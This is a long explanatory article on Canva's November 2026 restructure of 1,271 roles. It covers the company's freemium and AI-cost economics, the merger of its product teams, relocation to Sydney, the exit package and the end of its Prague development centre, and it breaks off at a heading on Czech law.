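# Canva's mass layoffs of November 2026

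## Canva and its free-and-paid business before the cuts

On 4 November 2026 Canva, an Australian company that makes online design software, announced a restructure affecting 1,271 people, or 22% of its staff. Some would be laid off, and others would change roles or relocate. Melanie Perkins, the chief executive, did not say how many would lose their jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026).

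### What Canva makes and who runs it

Canva lets people with no design training make social media graphics, posters, presentations and videos in a web browser or on a phone. Users start from a template, drag text and pictures into place, and share or print the result. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*, attributes much of the company's rise to timing, because Canva gave ordinary people an easy version of hard-to-learn tools just as social media and online video created a need for them.

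The idea for Canva grew out of Fusion Books, an online tool for designing school yearbooks that Perkins and Cliff Obrecht built as students in Perth. About 400 Australian schools used it at its peak. The pair then sought money to build a broader product, and more than 100 investors turned Perkins down. She and Obrecht founded Canva with Cameron Adams in 2013. Perkins became chief executive, Obrecht (now her husband) chief operating officer and Adams chief product officer, and all three still held those jobs in 2026. Canva is headquartered in Sydney.

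Canva has since moved into office software, where Microsoft and Google dominate. It launched a set of productivity tools called Visual Suite in 2022 and added spreadsheets and coding tools in April 2025. By September 2026, Canva's users had made 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents, according to company figures reported in *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* (Gordon, 2026). AI was central to this expansion, which is one reason Canva could not easily drop it when its costs rose.

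### How big it was

Canva is a private company, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its own announcements and press reports. It ended 2025 with 265 million monthly users, 20% more than a year earlier, and 31.2 million paid users. *‘We’re Still Only 1 Percent of the Way There’*, Conrad's interview with Adams, gives those figures and reports annual recurring revenue of $4 billion (all dollar amounts here are US dollars).

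A company calculates annual recurring revenue by projecting its subscription income at one moment over twelve months, so the figure can be well above what customers actually paid in the past year. Conrad raised this with Adams, saying a spike in the measure can just reflect a good month. Adams answered that Canva watches its figures closely and forecasts from them.

Some press coverage nonetheless gives the $4 billion as Canva's revenue "for 2025", which a later figure makes hard to believe. Canva took in $921.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 25.2%, according to The Next Web's *Canva’s backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation*. If that growth is measured against the same quarter of 2025, the earlier quarter brought in about $736 million. Assuming sales rose steadily from quarter to quarter, revenue for all of 2025 could not have been much more than $3.3 billion. Even four quarters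 at the 2026 rate would total only $3.7 billion. The gap probably comes from how Canva defines recurring revenue, but the quarterly figure is a better guide to the money coming in.

The 1,271 people Canva laid off in November 2026 were 22% of its staff, which implies a workforce of a little under 5,800 before the cuts. Its staff worked in 37 countries, according to *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’* (Stan, 2026).

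### Why free users used to be cheap

Canva sells software as a service (SaaS), meaning that customers use the program over the internet and usually pay a subscription instead of buying a copy to install. It uses a freemium model, in which most people use a free edition and a minority pay for more. At the end of 2025, a little under one in eight users paid, and about 234 million people used Canva each month for free.

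Some of those free users later start paying, and others bring in their employers. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, describes free users as a source of sales leads, which helps Canva keep down the average cost of winning a customer. Adams told Conrad that the company noticed groups of people using Canva inside large organisations and had to work out how to sell to them properly. Canva launched a full product for large organisations in 2024, and by early 2026 business customers accounted for more than $500 million of its recurring revenue.

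All of this depends on the free edition costing very little to provide. Canva's big expenses were the salaries of the engineers and designers who built the product, which it had to pay whether ten million or two hundred million people used it. Everyone can use the same template, and each additional person who opens it adds only a little storage and network traffic. Economists call the cost of serving one more customer the marginal cost, and for ordinary software it is close to zero. Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, called this "a lot of software's secret sauce" when he spoke to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI was supposed to power Canva’s next act*.

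### What generative AI does to the sums

Canva added generative AI, which produces text, images, video or designs on request, to its product in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. At first, it preferred the word "magic" to "AI" in its advertising. Gordon (2026) reported in April, in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*, that the venture capital firm a16z had ranked Canva as the third most used generative AI product on the web.

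A computer has to make each AI image afresh, unlike a template, and this matters a great deal to Canva's accounts. The cost of running an AI model each time someone uses it is called the inference cost. Hernandez compared it to owning a pickup truck. Building the truck corresponds to training the model, which happens before anyone uses it. Petrol and the mechanic's bills correspond to inference, and they continue for as long as somebody drives.

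Whether a business can afford this cost depends on its unit economics, meaning how much revenue each user brings in compared with the cost of serving them. Canva's $4 billion of recurring revenue works out to about $128 a year per paid user, but only $15 per user when free users are included. That $15 was plenty when the free users, who are the majority, cost almost nothing to serve.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI request costs Canva one cent and that every free user makes ten a month. The bill would be about $280 million a year, or 7% of recurring revenue, which a profitable company might well absorb as a marketing expense. At ten cents a request, it would be $2.8 billion. These prices are invented, and Canva's real ones may be very different, but the example shows why inference costs are a greater risk for a freemium company than for one where every user pays. The risk grows when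 a free feature is popular, because its heaviest users bring in no more money than the people who ignore it.

A company in this position can limit the use of its expensive features. In April 2026, Obrecht told Gordon that free users would get Canva's basic AI and a few credits for the more powerful models, while paid plans would cost up to $100 a month. Even the top plan, which he called "almost all-you-can-eat", would have some limits.

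Canva can also change whose models it runs. It pays outside companies to use third-party models, so the suppliers' prices directly affect its costs. It develops and runs in-house models itself, which gives it control over how large and costly a model it uses for each job. In-house models still require spending on chips and electricity, and on researchers before the first image is generated. Canva was already using both kinds by April 2026.

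That month it launched Canva AI 2.0, a set of features built around AI agents. An agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas earlier features gave one answer to each request. In one example from Gordon's report, an agent searches the web overnight for technology news, works out what is popular, then writes and schedules social media posts about it. A job like that is likely to call a model many times, and each call costs money.

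### The company that seemed to be an exception

Before 2026 Canva had a reputation for growing quickly while making a profit, which fast-growing start-ups seldom manage. Hinchliffe writes that it turned a profit five years in. Adams told Conrad in early 2026 that it had been profitable for seven years in a row. These claims come from the company, and they don't quite agree with each other. In March 2023 Canva's head of people had already counted a sixth profitable year in a row, which would make eight or nine by the end of 2025. The discrepancy may be only loose wording, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

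In a 2025 speech in Sydney, Obrecht put Canva's annualised revenue at $3.3 billion, up from $2.2 billion in May 2024, according to Capital Brief's *Canva revenue climbs 50% in just over a year amid enterprise growth*. It was $3.5 billion by October 2025 and $4 billion by the end of December. Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’* reported that the increase over 2025 was more than 40% and that Canva gained about four million paying subscribers that year.

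In March 2023, as job cuts spread through the technology industry, Canva's global head of people, Jennie Rogerson, said the company had no plans to lay anybody off. Canva then had 3,500 employees and had gone its first ten years without a mass layoff. *The $26 billion design startup Canva refuses to conduct layoffs* (Burton and Confino, 2023) reports that Rogerson explained this by pointing to the company's profits and to "Fewer Things Well", a slogan adopted in January 2022 that meant fewer goals, meetings and new hires. She said Canva had seen trouble coming and had not hired everyone it wanted.

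Canva also had a team called Pathways, which helped employees move to different jobs inside the company. One person in the Philippines moved from customer support to human resources, and a recruiter in China joined the design team. Pathways had received almost 300 applications and arranged 60 moves. That is under 2% of the workforce, so careful hiring and a growing business probably did more than retraining to make layoffs unnecessary.

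The careful hiring did not last. Canva reportedly added 1,000 employees in 2024, according to Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?*, and by November 2026 its workforce was almost two-thirds larger than when Rogerson gave her assurance.

Canva had already cut jobs before the November 2026 restructure. In 2025 it let go ten technical writers, most of its technical writing staff, after telling them to use AI in their work, and in 2026 it reportedly cut more than 30 finance roles, as Information Age's *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026) recalled. Stan, citing the technology news site The Information, called the November restructure Canva's first round of job cuts since its founding. Hinchliffe's narrower claim, that Canva had until then avoided a reduction on this scale, fits the facts better.

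Investors were waiting for Canva to list on the stock market. Obrecht said in November 2025 that a listing was "probably imminent in the next couple of years", and later gave 2027 as the target. A sale of employees' shares in August 2025 had valued the company at $42 billion.

Listed software companies were doing much worse. Investors feared that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would take their customers, and design software looked especially exposed because chatbots could increasingly make images and video. By April 2026 shares in Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, had fallen by more than 30% in twelve months. Figma, a younger design company, had lost almost 85% of its value since its stock market debut. Obrecht told Gordon that Canva had "fortunately avoided being hit by that SaaS apocalypse" and that its shares were still trading at the $42 billion valuation.

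Capital Brief, reporting from the Canva AI 2.0 launch in Los Angeles, wrote that the company had a rare advantage over other software firms because it was private, took in more cash than it spent, and could change on its own terms.

Obrecht's remark described the share price fairly, but the comparison made Canva look better than it should have. Thousands of investors reset Adobe's and Figma's prices every trading day. Canva's price came from occasional private sales, as Quartz (2026) pointed out, so a change in investors' mood would take longer to show up in it. Obrecht did not sound complacent. "If we're not going to disrupt ourselves, then we're going to be disrupted," he said in the same interview. Four months later, after Canva lowered its growth forecast, the company and two of its backers cut their valuations of it.

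## What Canva announced on 4 November 2026

About three months after those valuation cuts, Perkins told Canva's staff that the company would reorganise. Canva published her note explaining the plan, "An important update on our team", in its online newsroom on the morning of Wednesday 4 November, Sydney time. Some reports give the date as 3 November because it was still Tuesday in London and New York.

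Perkins called 2026 Canva's "hardest year yet" and wrote that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. In August, the company had cut its revenue growth forecast for the year from 30% to 20%. Information Age reported that she told staff she had spent months on the question and looked at "a wide range of alternatives" before deciding that "small changes won't be enough". She wrote that Canva needed to "refound" itself by going back to small teams that could make their own decisions.

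She also wrote that "new technology" was changing what people create and what they expect from the products they use, but she did not name AI. Xinhua's *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026) noted the omission and cited an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that the restructure would prepare Canva to build AI products. How far AI explains the cuts is disputed, and Perkins's account was mostly about how Canva organised its work.

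### What the figure of 1,271 counts

The 1,271 affected roles include jobs that Canva would abolish, jobs that would change, and jobs whose holders Canva would ask to move to "centralized hubs". Only people in the first group face redundancy, which means dismissal because the employer has abolished their job.

Some of the coverage left out people who would stay where they were and do a different job. The Guardian described Canva as "cutting or relocating more than 1,200 jobs", in a passage that Slashdot's *Canva To Cut Or Relocate 22% of Global Workforce* (2026) reposted, and Hinchliffe wrote that the company had "laid off or asked to relocate" 22% of its staff. *Canva to restructure operations, affecting 22% of workforce as growth slows* (Betz, 2026) listed job changes as well as layoffs and relocations.

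If 1,271 people were 22% of Canva's workforce, the total was about 5,780. Canva presumably rounded the percentage, so the true total could be anywhere from roughly 5,650 to 5,910. That leaves about 4,500 people who were not among the 1,271.

Perkins did not give the number of redundancies. She also did not break the total down by country or function, as Ingham (2026) noted in *Canva restructure hits 1,271 roles as growth slows*. When Information Age asked how many people would lose their jobs, Canva would not confirm a figure. Perkins's announcement is consistent with a quarter of the affected employees losing their jobs, which would be about 320 people, or 5.5% of the workforce, and also with three-quarters losing them, which would be about 950, or 16.5%.

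Canva's total of 1,271 affected roles includes people who kept working there, which makes comparisons with other companies' job cuts unreliable. Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026) mentioned two other Australian software companies that had cut staff that year, Atlassian with 1,600 jobs and WiseTech Global with 2,000. Those figures count only jobs cut. The comparable number for Canva is smaller than 1,271, perhaps much smaller.

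Canva itself may not have known on 4 November how many jobs would end. Perkins called relocation "a big decision for those being asked to consider it", which implies that people could say no. Someone who turned down a move to Sydney might then have to leave, but would already have counted as an affected employee.

### One product organisation in place of three teams

In the largest structural change, Perkins combined the Product, Growth and Platform teams into a single Product Org. Canva had divided much of the work on its software among those three teams.

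In most software companies, a product team builds the features that customers see, a growth team tries to attract users and persuade them to pay, and a platform team runs the shared systems underneath. Canva may have divided the work slightly differently. Suppose it wanted to let free users try a new image tool. Product would design the tool, Growth would decide when to show an offer to upgrade, and Platform would make sure the servers could handle the load. If each team has its own boss and priorities, the tool has to wait until it is near the top of all three teams' lists.

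Perkins described much the same problem, writing that improving one part of the product often meant going between the three teams "with more handovers and coordination than necessary". According to Information Age, she said Canva had tried "many ways" of reducing this complexity in recent years and wanted its people to spend more time building.

Generative AI probably made the old division more awkward, although Perkins did not make this argument. When an extra free user cost almost nothing, a growth team could promote a feature heavily without adding much to anyone else's bill. Once every AI request costs money, a successful promotion can become a problem for whoever pays for the computing. It helps to have one person responsible for both growth and computing costs.

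A merger does not remove the need to coordinate, since the designer of the image tool still has to talk to the people who run the servers. Combining three departments into one larger department also seems at odds with returning to small teams. The plan makes more sense if each small team inside the new organisation has everyone it needs to take a feature from idea to release. Greenwood (2026), in *Canva exit package praised as tech company announces layoffs*, reported that Canva wanted to give individual teams this sort of end-to-end ownership. To do that, it also had to change what people's jobs covered.

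### Broader jobs and fewer managers

Perkins wrote that Canva was "reducing subspecialisation", which meant merging narrow specialist roles into broader ones. A hypothetical engineer who had worked only on exporting videos might take on more of the video editor. A small team cannot take full responsibility for a feature if it has to borrow a different specialist for each step.

She also wanted teams to have "the right mix of skills and experience for the chapter ahead". She did not say in that passage which skills had become less useful. Information Age reported, without naming a source, that it understood generative AI tools were changing both the skills Canva needed and how it structured teams.

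If Canva combines two specialist jobs into one broad job, one person may get the new role while the other becomes redundant. The same can happen with "consolidating overlapping responsibilities", another change Perkins listed. Canva had moved people between jobs before through its Pathways team, but that team worked from employees' applications, whereas this time the company was deciding which roles would change.

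Broader jobs are risky for a company of Canva's size. A start-up with fifty employees needs people who can do a bit of everything, but a service as large as Canva also needs some specialists with deep knowledge of difficult subjects such as payments or security. Whether Canva gains from the change depends on which specialisms it gave up, and it did not publish a list.

The restructure also removed layers of management, which Perkins called "collapsing layers to broaden ownership". She wanted to give teams the freedom they lacked to make their own decisions. Each manager who reviews a proposal can delay it or send it back, so with fewer layers, the people doing the work can get an answer sooner or decide without asking.

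Giving each manager more direct reports can eliminate many management jobs. Canva has not published its ratio of managers to staff, so the ratios used here are invented. Everyone except the chief executive has one direct manager, so a company of 5,780 people needs about 960 managers if each has six direct reports, and about 640 if each has nine. Moving from six to nine would leave about 320 people without a management job. Some of them might go back to designing or writing code, and others might leave.

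### Sydney as the main base

Canva chose Sydney as the main base for more of its product teams and for other roles where it thought close collaboration mattered. According to Information Age, Perkins said Canva's spread across 37 countries had brought "enormous benefits and talent" but had made difficult problems harder to solve, because the people needed were rarely in one place.

Australia's distance from other technology centres makes this a problem. At 5 pm in Sydney in November it is 6 am in London and 7 am in Prague, so ordinary office hours in Europe and Sydney do not overlap. A question sent from Europe in the morning arrives in the Sydney evening, and the answer may not come until the next day. Office hours in California and Sydney overlap by about three hours. Moving a whole team to one city removes the delay.

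It also requires people to move to Sydney. Employees in Melbourne would be moving within Australia, but those in Europe may need a visa, a new school for their children and a new job for their partner. Perkins promised "comprehensive support" to those who moved. Canva also removed one alternative to moving by ending development work in Prague.

Hiring around the world had let Canva recruit good people who did not want to live in Australia, and some of them presumably still did not. By concentrating its product teams in Sydney, Canva accepted that it would lose some of these people in return for faster work among those who moved. Perkins acknowledged both the loss and the benefit in her note, but did not estimate how many employees would agree to move.

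### Two or three days in the office

Canva expected most of its hybrid employees to work from their local office two to three days a week from January 2027, so the rule did not by itself require anyone to move to Sydney.

The reason was again collaboration. Perkins wanted "more teams together in person", as quoted in Slashdot's repost of The Guardian's report. Attendance only achieves this if teammates use the same office. Somebody who travels to an office in one country and spends the day on video calls to another gains very little. The office rule therefore depends on the relocations to work well.

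The attendance requirement also affected many people outside Canva's official count of 1,271. If most hybrid staff had to come in on set days, many employees whose jobs and home cities stayed the same would still have to rearrange their weeks. Anyone who had settled far from the office had to decide what to do.

Ingham cited a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 9% of firms had seen staff resign after the firms removed remote working options. The survey does not show how many people resigned at each firm, and Canva's rule was milder than a ban on remote work, because most hybrid staff could still work from home two or three days a week. The survey is therefore weak evidence about Canva, but it suggests that some departures in 2027 could result from the restructure without appearing in its figures.

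### How staff found out

The note went to all employees, but they did not all learn at the same time whether they were affected. Perkins wrote that those affected would receive a calendar invitation to an optional individual meeting with a senior leader in their area to discuss next steps and support. Stan reported that the timing of these meetings would vary with local rules.

Employment law explains much of the variation. European Union rules require an employer considering collective redundancies above certain thresholds to consult workers' representatives while the plan can still change, and to notify a public authority. Australia's industry awards, which set minimum conditions for many employees, generally require consultation after an employer has definitely decided on a major change. American federal law, where it applies, requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A company with employees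 in all these places cannot lawfully dismiss them all on the same day by the same procedure.

This could also help explain the missing redundancy figure. If Canva had published an exact number while it still had to consult staff in some countries, those staff could have argued that the consultation was a sham. Canva did not give this as its reason, and this concern would not have prevented it from giving an estimate or publishing a number for countries where the decisions were final.

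Outgoing staff would keep access to their work Gmail and Slack accounts until the end of that week. Those who left then would lose access before the all-staff meeting on Tuesday 10 November, which Canva scheduled so that Perkins and her colleagues could explain the changes and answer questions.

Perkins wrote in the note that she was "deeply sorry for the pain and disruption" the changes would cause. She told departing staff that the decisions did not diminish their talent or the value of their work. They would receive at least six months' salary, along with other support.

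### Earlier fears and the denial about Leonardo.Ai

Canva's employees had worried about job cuts for months. Earlier in 2026 Obrecht posted a message on Slack, the company's internal chat service, linking to a viral post about the AI company Anthropic, which had put out 73 releases in 52 days, or about ten a week. "This is the new bar," he wrote, adding that Canva would not be competitive unless it worked at the same speed. The message alarmed staff, and Canva moved to calm fears of job cuts, according to Capital Brief's *‘This is a new bar’*. Someone later deleted the post.

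A more specific dispute followed in July over Leonardo.Ai, an AI start-up founded by JJ Fiasson that Canva had bought in 2024. The Australian, a national newspaper, reported that Canva had "quietly benched" the unit, which worked on AI video, and that staff expected "many if not most" of their colleagues to lose their jobs in a shake-out. It cited internal sources at Leonardo's North Sydney headquarters.

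Canva denied that it planned to cut jobs at Leonardo AI. According to Capital Brief's *Canva rules out job cuts as part of Leonardo AI integration*, the company said it was speeding up an integration it had always intended and was not retreating. Both accounts say Canva was restructuring the unit, but they differ on what would happen to its staff.

Canva's November announcement gave no breakdown by team, so the total does not show whether any Leonardo employees lost their jobs, changed roles or moved. The Leonardo staff who spoke to The Australian may have been right about their own unit, or wrong about it but right to worry about the company as a whole.

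The November layoffs do not prove that the July denial was false. Canva was answering a question about one unit, and it lowered its growth forecast the following month, which could have changed its plans. But Perkins wrote in November that she had been thinking about the restructure for months. Planning could therefore have begun around the time of the denial, though she gave no starting date. After the layoffs, staff had good reason to be cautious about narrow assurances from the company.

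### The first public reactions

Much of the early public response was favourable. Lin (2026), in *‘A master-class in how to handle layoffs’*, reported that LinkedIn users applauded the support Canva offered to departing staff. The headline phrase came from Jasveer Singh, chief executive of the dating company KnotDating, who also called the announcement "thoughtful, honest and generous", according to Greenwood.

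Hinchliffe also praised Perkins's candour, and wrote that more companies should be so honest when things go wrong. She had profiled Perkins for *Fortune* in 2022 and had followed her since, so she could judge the tone of the note better than most, but she was hardly a detached reader. Perkins admitted that Canva's organisation had become slow and complicated and that earlier attempts to fix it had not worked well enough, but she was much less open about how many people would lose their jobs. Information Age was less enthusiastic, and headed part of its report "Avoiding the AI elephant in the room".

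Singh runs a company, and people in his position tend to judge layoffs as employers. The first reports included little from the 1,271 affected employees. Greenwood, Xinhua, The Straits Times and Human Resources Director quoted no union official or Australian politician, and no one they identified as a Canva employee apart from Perkins. Unions and politicians may have commented without being quoted, but the praise in this early coverage came mainly from people whose own jobs were not at stake.

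## What departing staff were offered

Most early praise was for Canva's exit package. Perkins promised everyone who left "at least six months of salary, inclusive of statutory entitlements, regardless of location", Information Age reported. Canva also offered healthcare, help finding work, a laptop, easier terms on company shares and the chance of a $10,000 grant.

When Canva laid off its technical writers in 2025, it offered them career coaching and at least six months' pay, according to ChannelNews' *Canva Lays Off Technical Writers Amid AI Push*. In the November 2026 restructure, it offered the same minimum pay to a much larger group.

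### How the legal minimum fits into the six months

Canva's six months' pay included statutory entitlements, which are payments an employer owes by law when it ends somebody's job. Someone with a legal right to two months' pay would therefore get six months in total, four more than the law required.

A 35-year-old who has worked full-time for Canva in Sydney for four years is entitled to at least eight weeks' redundancy pay, according to *Redundancy pay*, a guide from the Fair Work Ombudsman, the government agency that advises on Australian workplace law. The Ombudsman's *Dismissal* lists a further three weeks' notice, which an employer can pay out instead of having the person work it. The legal minimum is therefore 11 weeks' pay. Canva's six months' pay is 26 weeks, 15 more than that minimum.

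If the employee earned A$130,000 a year, or A$2,500 a week, they would receive A$65,000, including the legal minimum of A$27,500. An employee over 45 with the same service would be entitled to one more week of notice, which would raise the legal minimum to 12 weeks' pay but leave the total unchanged.

Canva's own contribution could be smaller for staff with unused holiday. An Australian employer must pay out unused leave when somebody leaves, so it is also a statutory entitlement, and on a literal reading of Perkins's phrase Canva could count it towards the 26 weeks. Three weeks of unused leave would then cut Canva's contribution from 15 weeks to 12. Employers usually treat leave as money already earned and pay it separately, but the phrase allows either reading.

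Canva's six-month minimum is the same regardless of length of service, so it adds the most to the legal entitlements of its newest staff. Someone dismissed after eight months would usually be entitled to one week's notice and no redundancy pay, so 25 of the 26 weeks would be beyond what the law requires. After nine years, the legal minimum is 20 weeks, so Canva adds only six.

People who turned down a move to Sydney may also have had a legal claim to redundancy pay. The Fair Work Ombudsman advises that employees may be entitled to it if their refusal to relocate is reasonable. Someone with children at school in Melbourne would probably find that easier to argue than someone whose new office was across town.

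### American law and other companies' terms

Employers in the United States usually owe no severance. No federal law requires it, although a union agreement or a state or local law may, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources staff. New Jersey made severance compulsory in large layoffs in 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey’s Mini-WARN Act Amendments, Including Mandatory Severance, Now in Effect*. Covered employers in the state owe a week's pay for each full year of service, and four more weeks if they give less than 90 days' notice, according to the compliance firm J. J. Keller. An employee with four years' service would get four weeks' pay, or eight with less than 90 days' notice. In most other states, nearly all of Canva's 26 weeks would be voluntary.

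Lin compared Canva's offer with the technology industry's 2024 average of 11.2 weeks, a figure from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Canva's minimum is more than twice that. In Australia, Canva's home country, the comparison slightly overstates the offer's generosity, because the legal minimum for the four-year employee is only slightly below that average.

Two other technology companies that cut jobs in March 2026 tied their payments to length of service. Oracle gave its American staff four weeks' pay for the first year and one week for each further year, up to 26 weeks for 23 years or more. Atlassian (2026) offered at least 16 weeks plus one for each year of service. The table shows the resulting weeks of pay, with the Australian minimum for someone aged 45 or under.

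| Years of service | Australian legal minimum | Oracle (US staff) | Atlassian | Canva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 18 | At least 26 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 20 | At least 26 |
| 9 | 20 | 12 | 25 | At least 26 |
| 12 | 16 | 15 | 28 | At least 26 |

The Australian minimum falls after ten years of service because redundancy pay drops from 16 weeks to 12, around when employees normally qualify for long service leave. Atlassian's formula overtakes Canva's minimum after ten years as well. That would have made little difference to most people leaving Canva, which was 13 years old and had hired much of its staff recently.

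### Healthcare, job hunting and grants

Canva promised 12 months of continued healthcare, but only in countries where it already provided cover. Lin reported this limit, though some shorter accounts left it out. A year's cover could be worth thousands of dollars to the many Americans who get health insurance through their employer and can lose it along with their job. Australians can use their public health system. Atlassian's equivalent benefit lasted six months.

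Departing staff also kept Canva Care, an employee assistance programme, for a year. Such programmes typically offer confidential counselling paid for by the employer, and Canva's covers family members too.

Canva offered leavers who were looking for work one-on-one coaching, interview practice and a year of LinkedIn Premium. It also assigned some of its recruiters to review résumés. Greenwood reported that leavers could join a directory that Canva would share with investors, partners and industry contacts. The directory may be the most useful of these, since an introduction could help someone stand out among the many people with similar experience applying for the same jobs at once.

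Departing staff could also keep their company MacBooks. Atlassian asked for its laptops back and paid $1,000 towards new equipment. A designer who wants to start freelancing the following week is probably better off with the laptop.

The most unusual part of the package was the Canva Collective Fund, which offered $10,000 grants to eligible departing staff who wanted to start a business or run a project to benefit their community. Canva said it would take no ownership of anything they made. Applications were due to close on 14 December. Canva told Lin that within days people had applied with plans to write a book, set up a sustainable farm and go back to school.

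Canva did not disclose how many $10,000 grants it would award. A hundred would cost it $1 million and a thousand would cost $10 million, so the number matters a lot in judging how serious the offer was. Until Canva awards the grants, departing staff can count only on the salary.

### What the shares are worth

Canva gives employees equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, as part of their pay. Employees at technology companies usually earn their equity gradually, a process called vesting. Many companies also impose a one-year "cliff", under which new employees earn nothing until their first anniversary, when they receive the first year's portion all at once. Canva removed the cliff for departing staff who had joined within the past year.

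Suppose a new employee receives a grant of 48 shares that vest monthly over four years, and loses the job after nine months. The employee would leave with nothing under a one-year cliff, but would keep nine of the 48 shares if the cliff were removed. Canva's actual schedule may differ, but removing the cliff matters most to people who were close to their first anniversary.

Selling those nine shares is harder. Someone who leaves a listed company can sell vested shares on almost any trading day, but Canva is unlisted, so its former employees generally have to wait until the company arranges a sale or goes public.

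The last big opportunity to sell shares was in August 2025, when eligible current and former staff could sell up to $3 million of vested equity at $1,646.14 a share, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Obrecht said investors had wanted far more shares than were on offer, according to The Nightly's *WA-founded success story Canva soars to valuation of $65b*. The inclusion of former staff is encouraging for departing staff, but the sale does not oblige Canva to hold another or to include them.

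At the 2025 price, nine shares would sell for about $14,800. Canva has since cut its own valuation to about $30.6 billion, according to Xinhua. At that valuation, the nine shares would be worth roughly $10,800, assuming the total number of Canva shares has not changed. Both figures are estimates of what a buyer might pay, and a departing employee cannot turn the shares into cash until someone buys them.

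A stock market listing would bring buyers for the shares, but nobody knows when it will happen or at what price. Experts told Fortune (2025) to expect one in 2026, and Obrecht later gave 2027 as the target. Early shareholders often have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, and the share price can fall in that time, as Figma's has since its debut.

Some leavers may hold options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. That price could be a particular problem for the people the cliff change was meant to help, because they joined after the August 2025 sale. If Canva based their price on its $42 billion valuation, they would now have to pay more for a share than Canva's own current valuation of it. They would have kept their options but would have no reason to use them unless the value recovered.

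### How people judged the package

By 9 November, Canadian HR Reporter had covered the attention the package was getting in *Canva goes viral for generous severance packages* (2026). One Instagram user asked, "How do I apply to be fired by Canva?" Mark Di Stefano, who edits a column at the Australian Financial Review, called the package "exceedingly generous".

The warm response may be partly because Canva was offering more at a time when fewer companies were. An October survey by the workforce company LHH, which Lin cited, found that 56% of American employers had improved their severance terms in the previous two years, down from 76% in LHH's earlier survey.

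People also praised the tone of Perkins's note, which a commenter on her LinkedIn post called "empathetic" and "transparent". "Empathetic" seems fair, but "transparent" is too generous because the note didn't mention AI or give the number of redundancies.

Earlier in the year, Obrecht's Slack message about Anthropic's pace had included an image putting that company's headcount at roughly 2,300 to 2,500, about half of Canva's. Capital Brief reported that as fear of cuts spread, Perkins posted a message to reassure staff, and a spokesperson said there were no plans for layoffs, which may well have been true at the time.

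The technical writers who lost their jobs in 2025 told reporters that Canva had assured them that adopting AI would not lead to job losses, according to ChannelNews. They had received the same six months' minimum as the November leavers, but this did not settle their grievance over that assurance.

Greenwood quoted a social media user called socialistMAD, who predicted that "fine print" in the November package would let Canva claim something back from any business that did well. Canva's promise to take no ownership contradicts this. The user's other criticism, that the package "really gives you no security", is harder to dismiss because the six months' pay runs out in early May 2027, and someone who needs nine months to find work will spend the last three without a salary.

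Criticism from the staff who left in November was harder to find. They may have been satisfied, but they also had reasons to keep quiet in public. Some were applying for grants from Canva, and many would need a reference or hoped to join a future share sale.

Generous terms are also not evidence that Canva needed to cut the jobs. If 320 to 950 people lost their jobs and their average salary was $100,000 (an invented figure), six months' pay would cost Canva $16 million to $47.5 million, at most about 5% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Canva would save the same amount in salaries within six months.

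A company that can afford these terms is unlikely to be cutting jobs to stay solvent, and Perkins did not say it was. She argued that growth had slowed and the organisation had become too complicated. Merging three teams might make it simpler, but Canva could have merged them and kept everyone. To justify the redundancies, it would need to show that the new organisation had too little work for those people, or that it needed the money from their salaries for something else.

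## The end of development in Prague

Nearly all of the roughly 50 people at Canva's development centre in Prague lost their jobs in the restructure, according to Sedlák's *Trh s AI má další oběť* ("The AI market has another victim"), published by the Czech technology site Lupa.cz.

### From Smartmockups to Canva's Czech team

The Prague centre grew out of Smartmockups, a start-up that Ondřej Nekvinda and Lukáš Zajíc founded in 2016 in Liberec, in the north of the Czech Republic. Smartmockups built a library of mockups, ready-made pictures of products on which users place their designs. Someone who has drawn a logo can see it on a mug or a T-shirt without making the product or hiring a photographer. The software typically bends the design to fit the surface and overlays the photograph's shadows and creases, so that the logo looks printed on.

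Canva bought Smartmockups in 2021, along with Kaleido AI, an Austrian company whose software removes the background from photographs. A staff profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle implies that the Smartmockups sale was in 2019, but this looks like a mistake, since Canva's own profile on StartupJobs, *Canva*, gives 2021. One of Smartmockups' founders stayed on to lead the Czech team.

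According to Welcome to the Jungle's *Canva CZ*, that team ran Canva's mockup generator, which users could open from the home page or while editing a design. Some of the work in Prague later moved into 3D graphics. In August 2026, Canva advertised a Prague job, *Senior Frontend Engineer* (2026), on a team building software that draws 3D scenes in a web browser. This was a natural next step for people who made mockups, because users can turn a 3D model of a mug around instead of seeing it from only one angle. It is unclear from the advertisement how many of the 3D team worked in Prague.

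Canva's *Workplace Experience Specialist* (2026) shows that the company was also recruiting someone that summer to look after its office on Na Příkopě street in the city centre. The engineering advertisement went up on 15 August, less than twelve weeks before the restructure. Companies often leave vacancies open while their executives are discussing cuts, so this is weak evidence of when Canva decided to restructure. It does suggest that the people running the 3D team still expected to have work for Prague.

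### What Lupa reported, and who has confirmed it

Sedlák wrote that Canva had employed about 50 people in Prague, that the great majority had received notice and had a few days to leave, and that the development centre was "essentially" ending. Sedlák attributed the news about the centre to Lupa's own information, without naming a source, and did not quote Canva, the Smartmockups founders or any employee.

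Public confirmation is hard to find. CDR.cz's *Canvu používají stovky milionů lidí* (2026), another Czech account of the restructure, came out on 5 November and did not mention Prague. Sedlák later linked to the Canva story in an article about a different company, but that is the same reporter relying on the same information.

The size of the team is better supported, because Canva's StartupJobs profile also lists a team of 50 in the Czech Republic. The rest of the report is plausible, since Perkins's plan put small product teams far from Sydney at risk. Still, "the great majority" and "essentially" are both consistent with a few people having kept their jobs. Sedlák noted that some Canva employees worldwide could relocate, but did not say whether anyone in Prague had been offered this.

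### What Czech law requires

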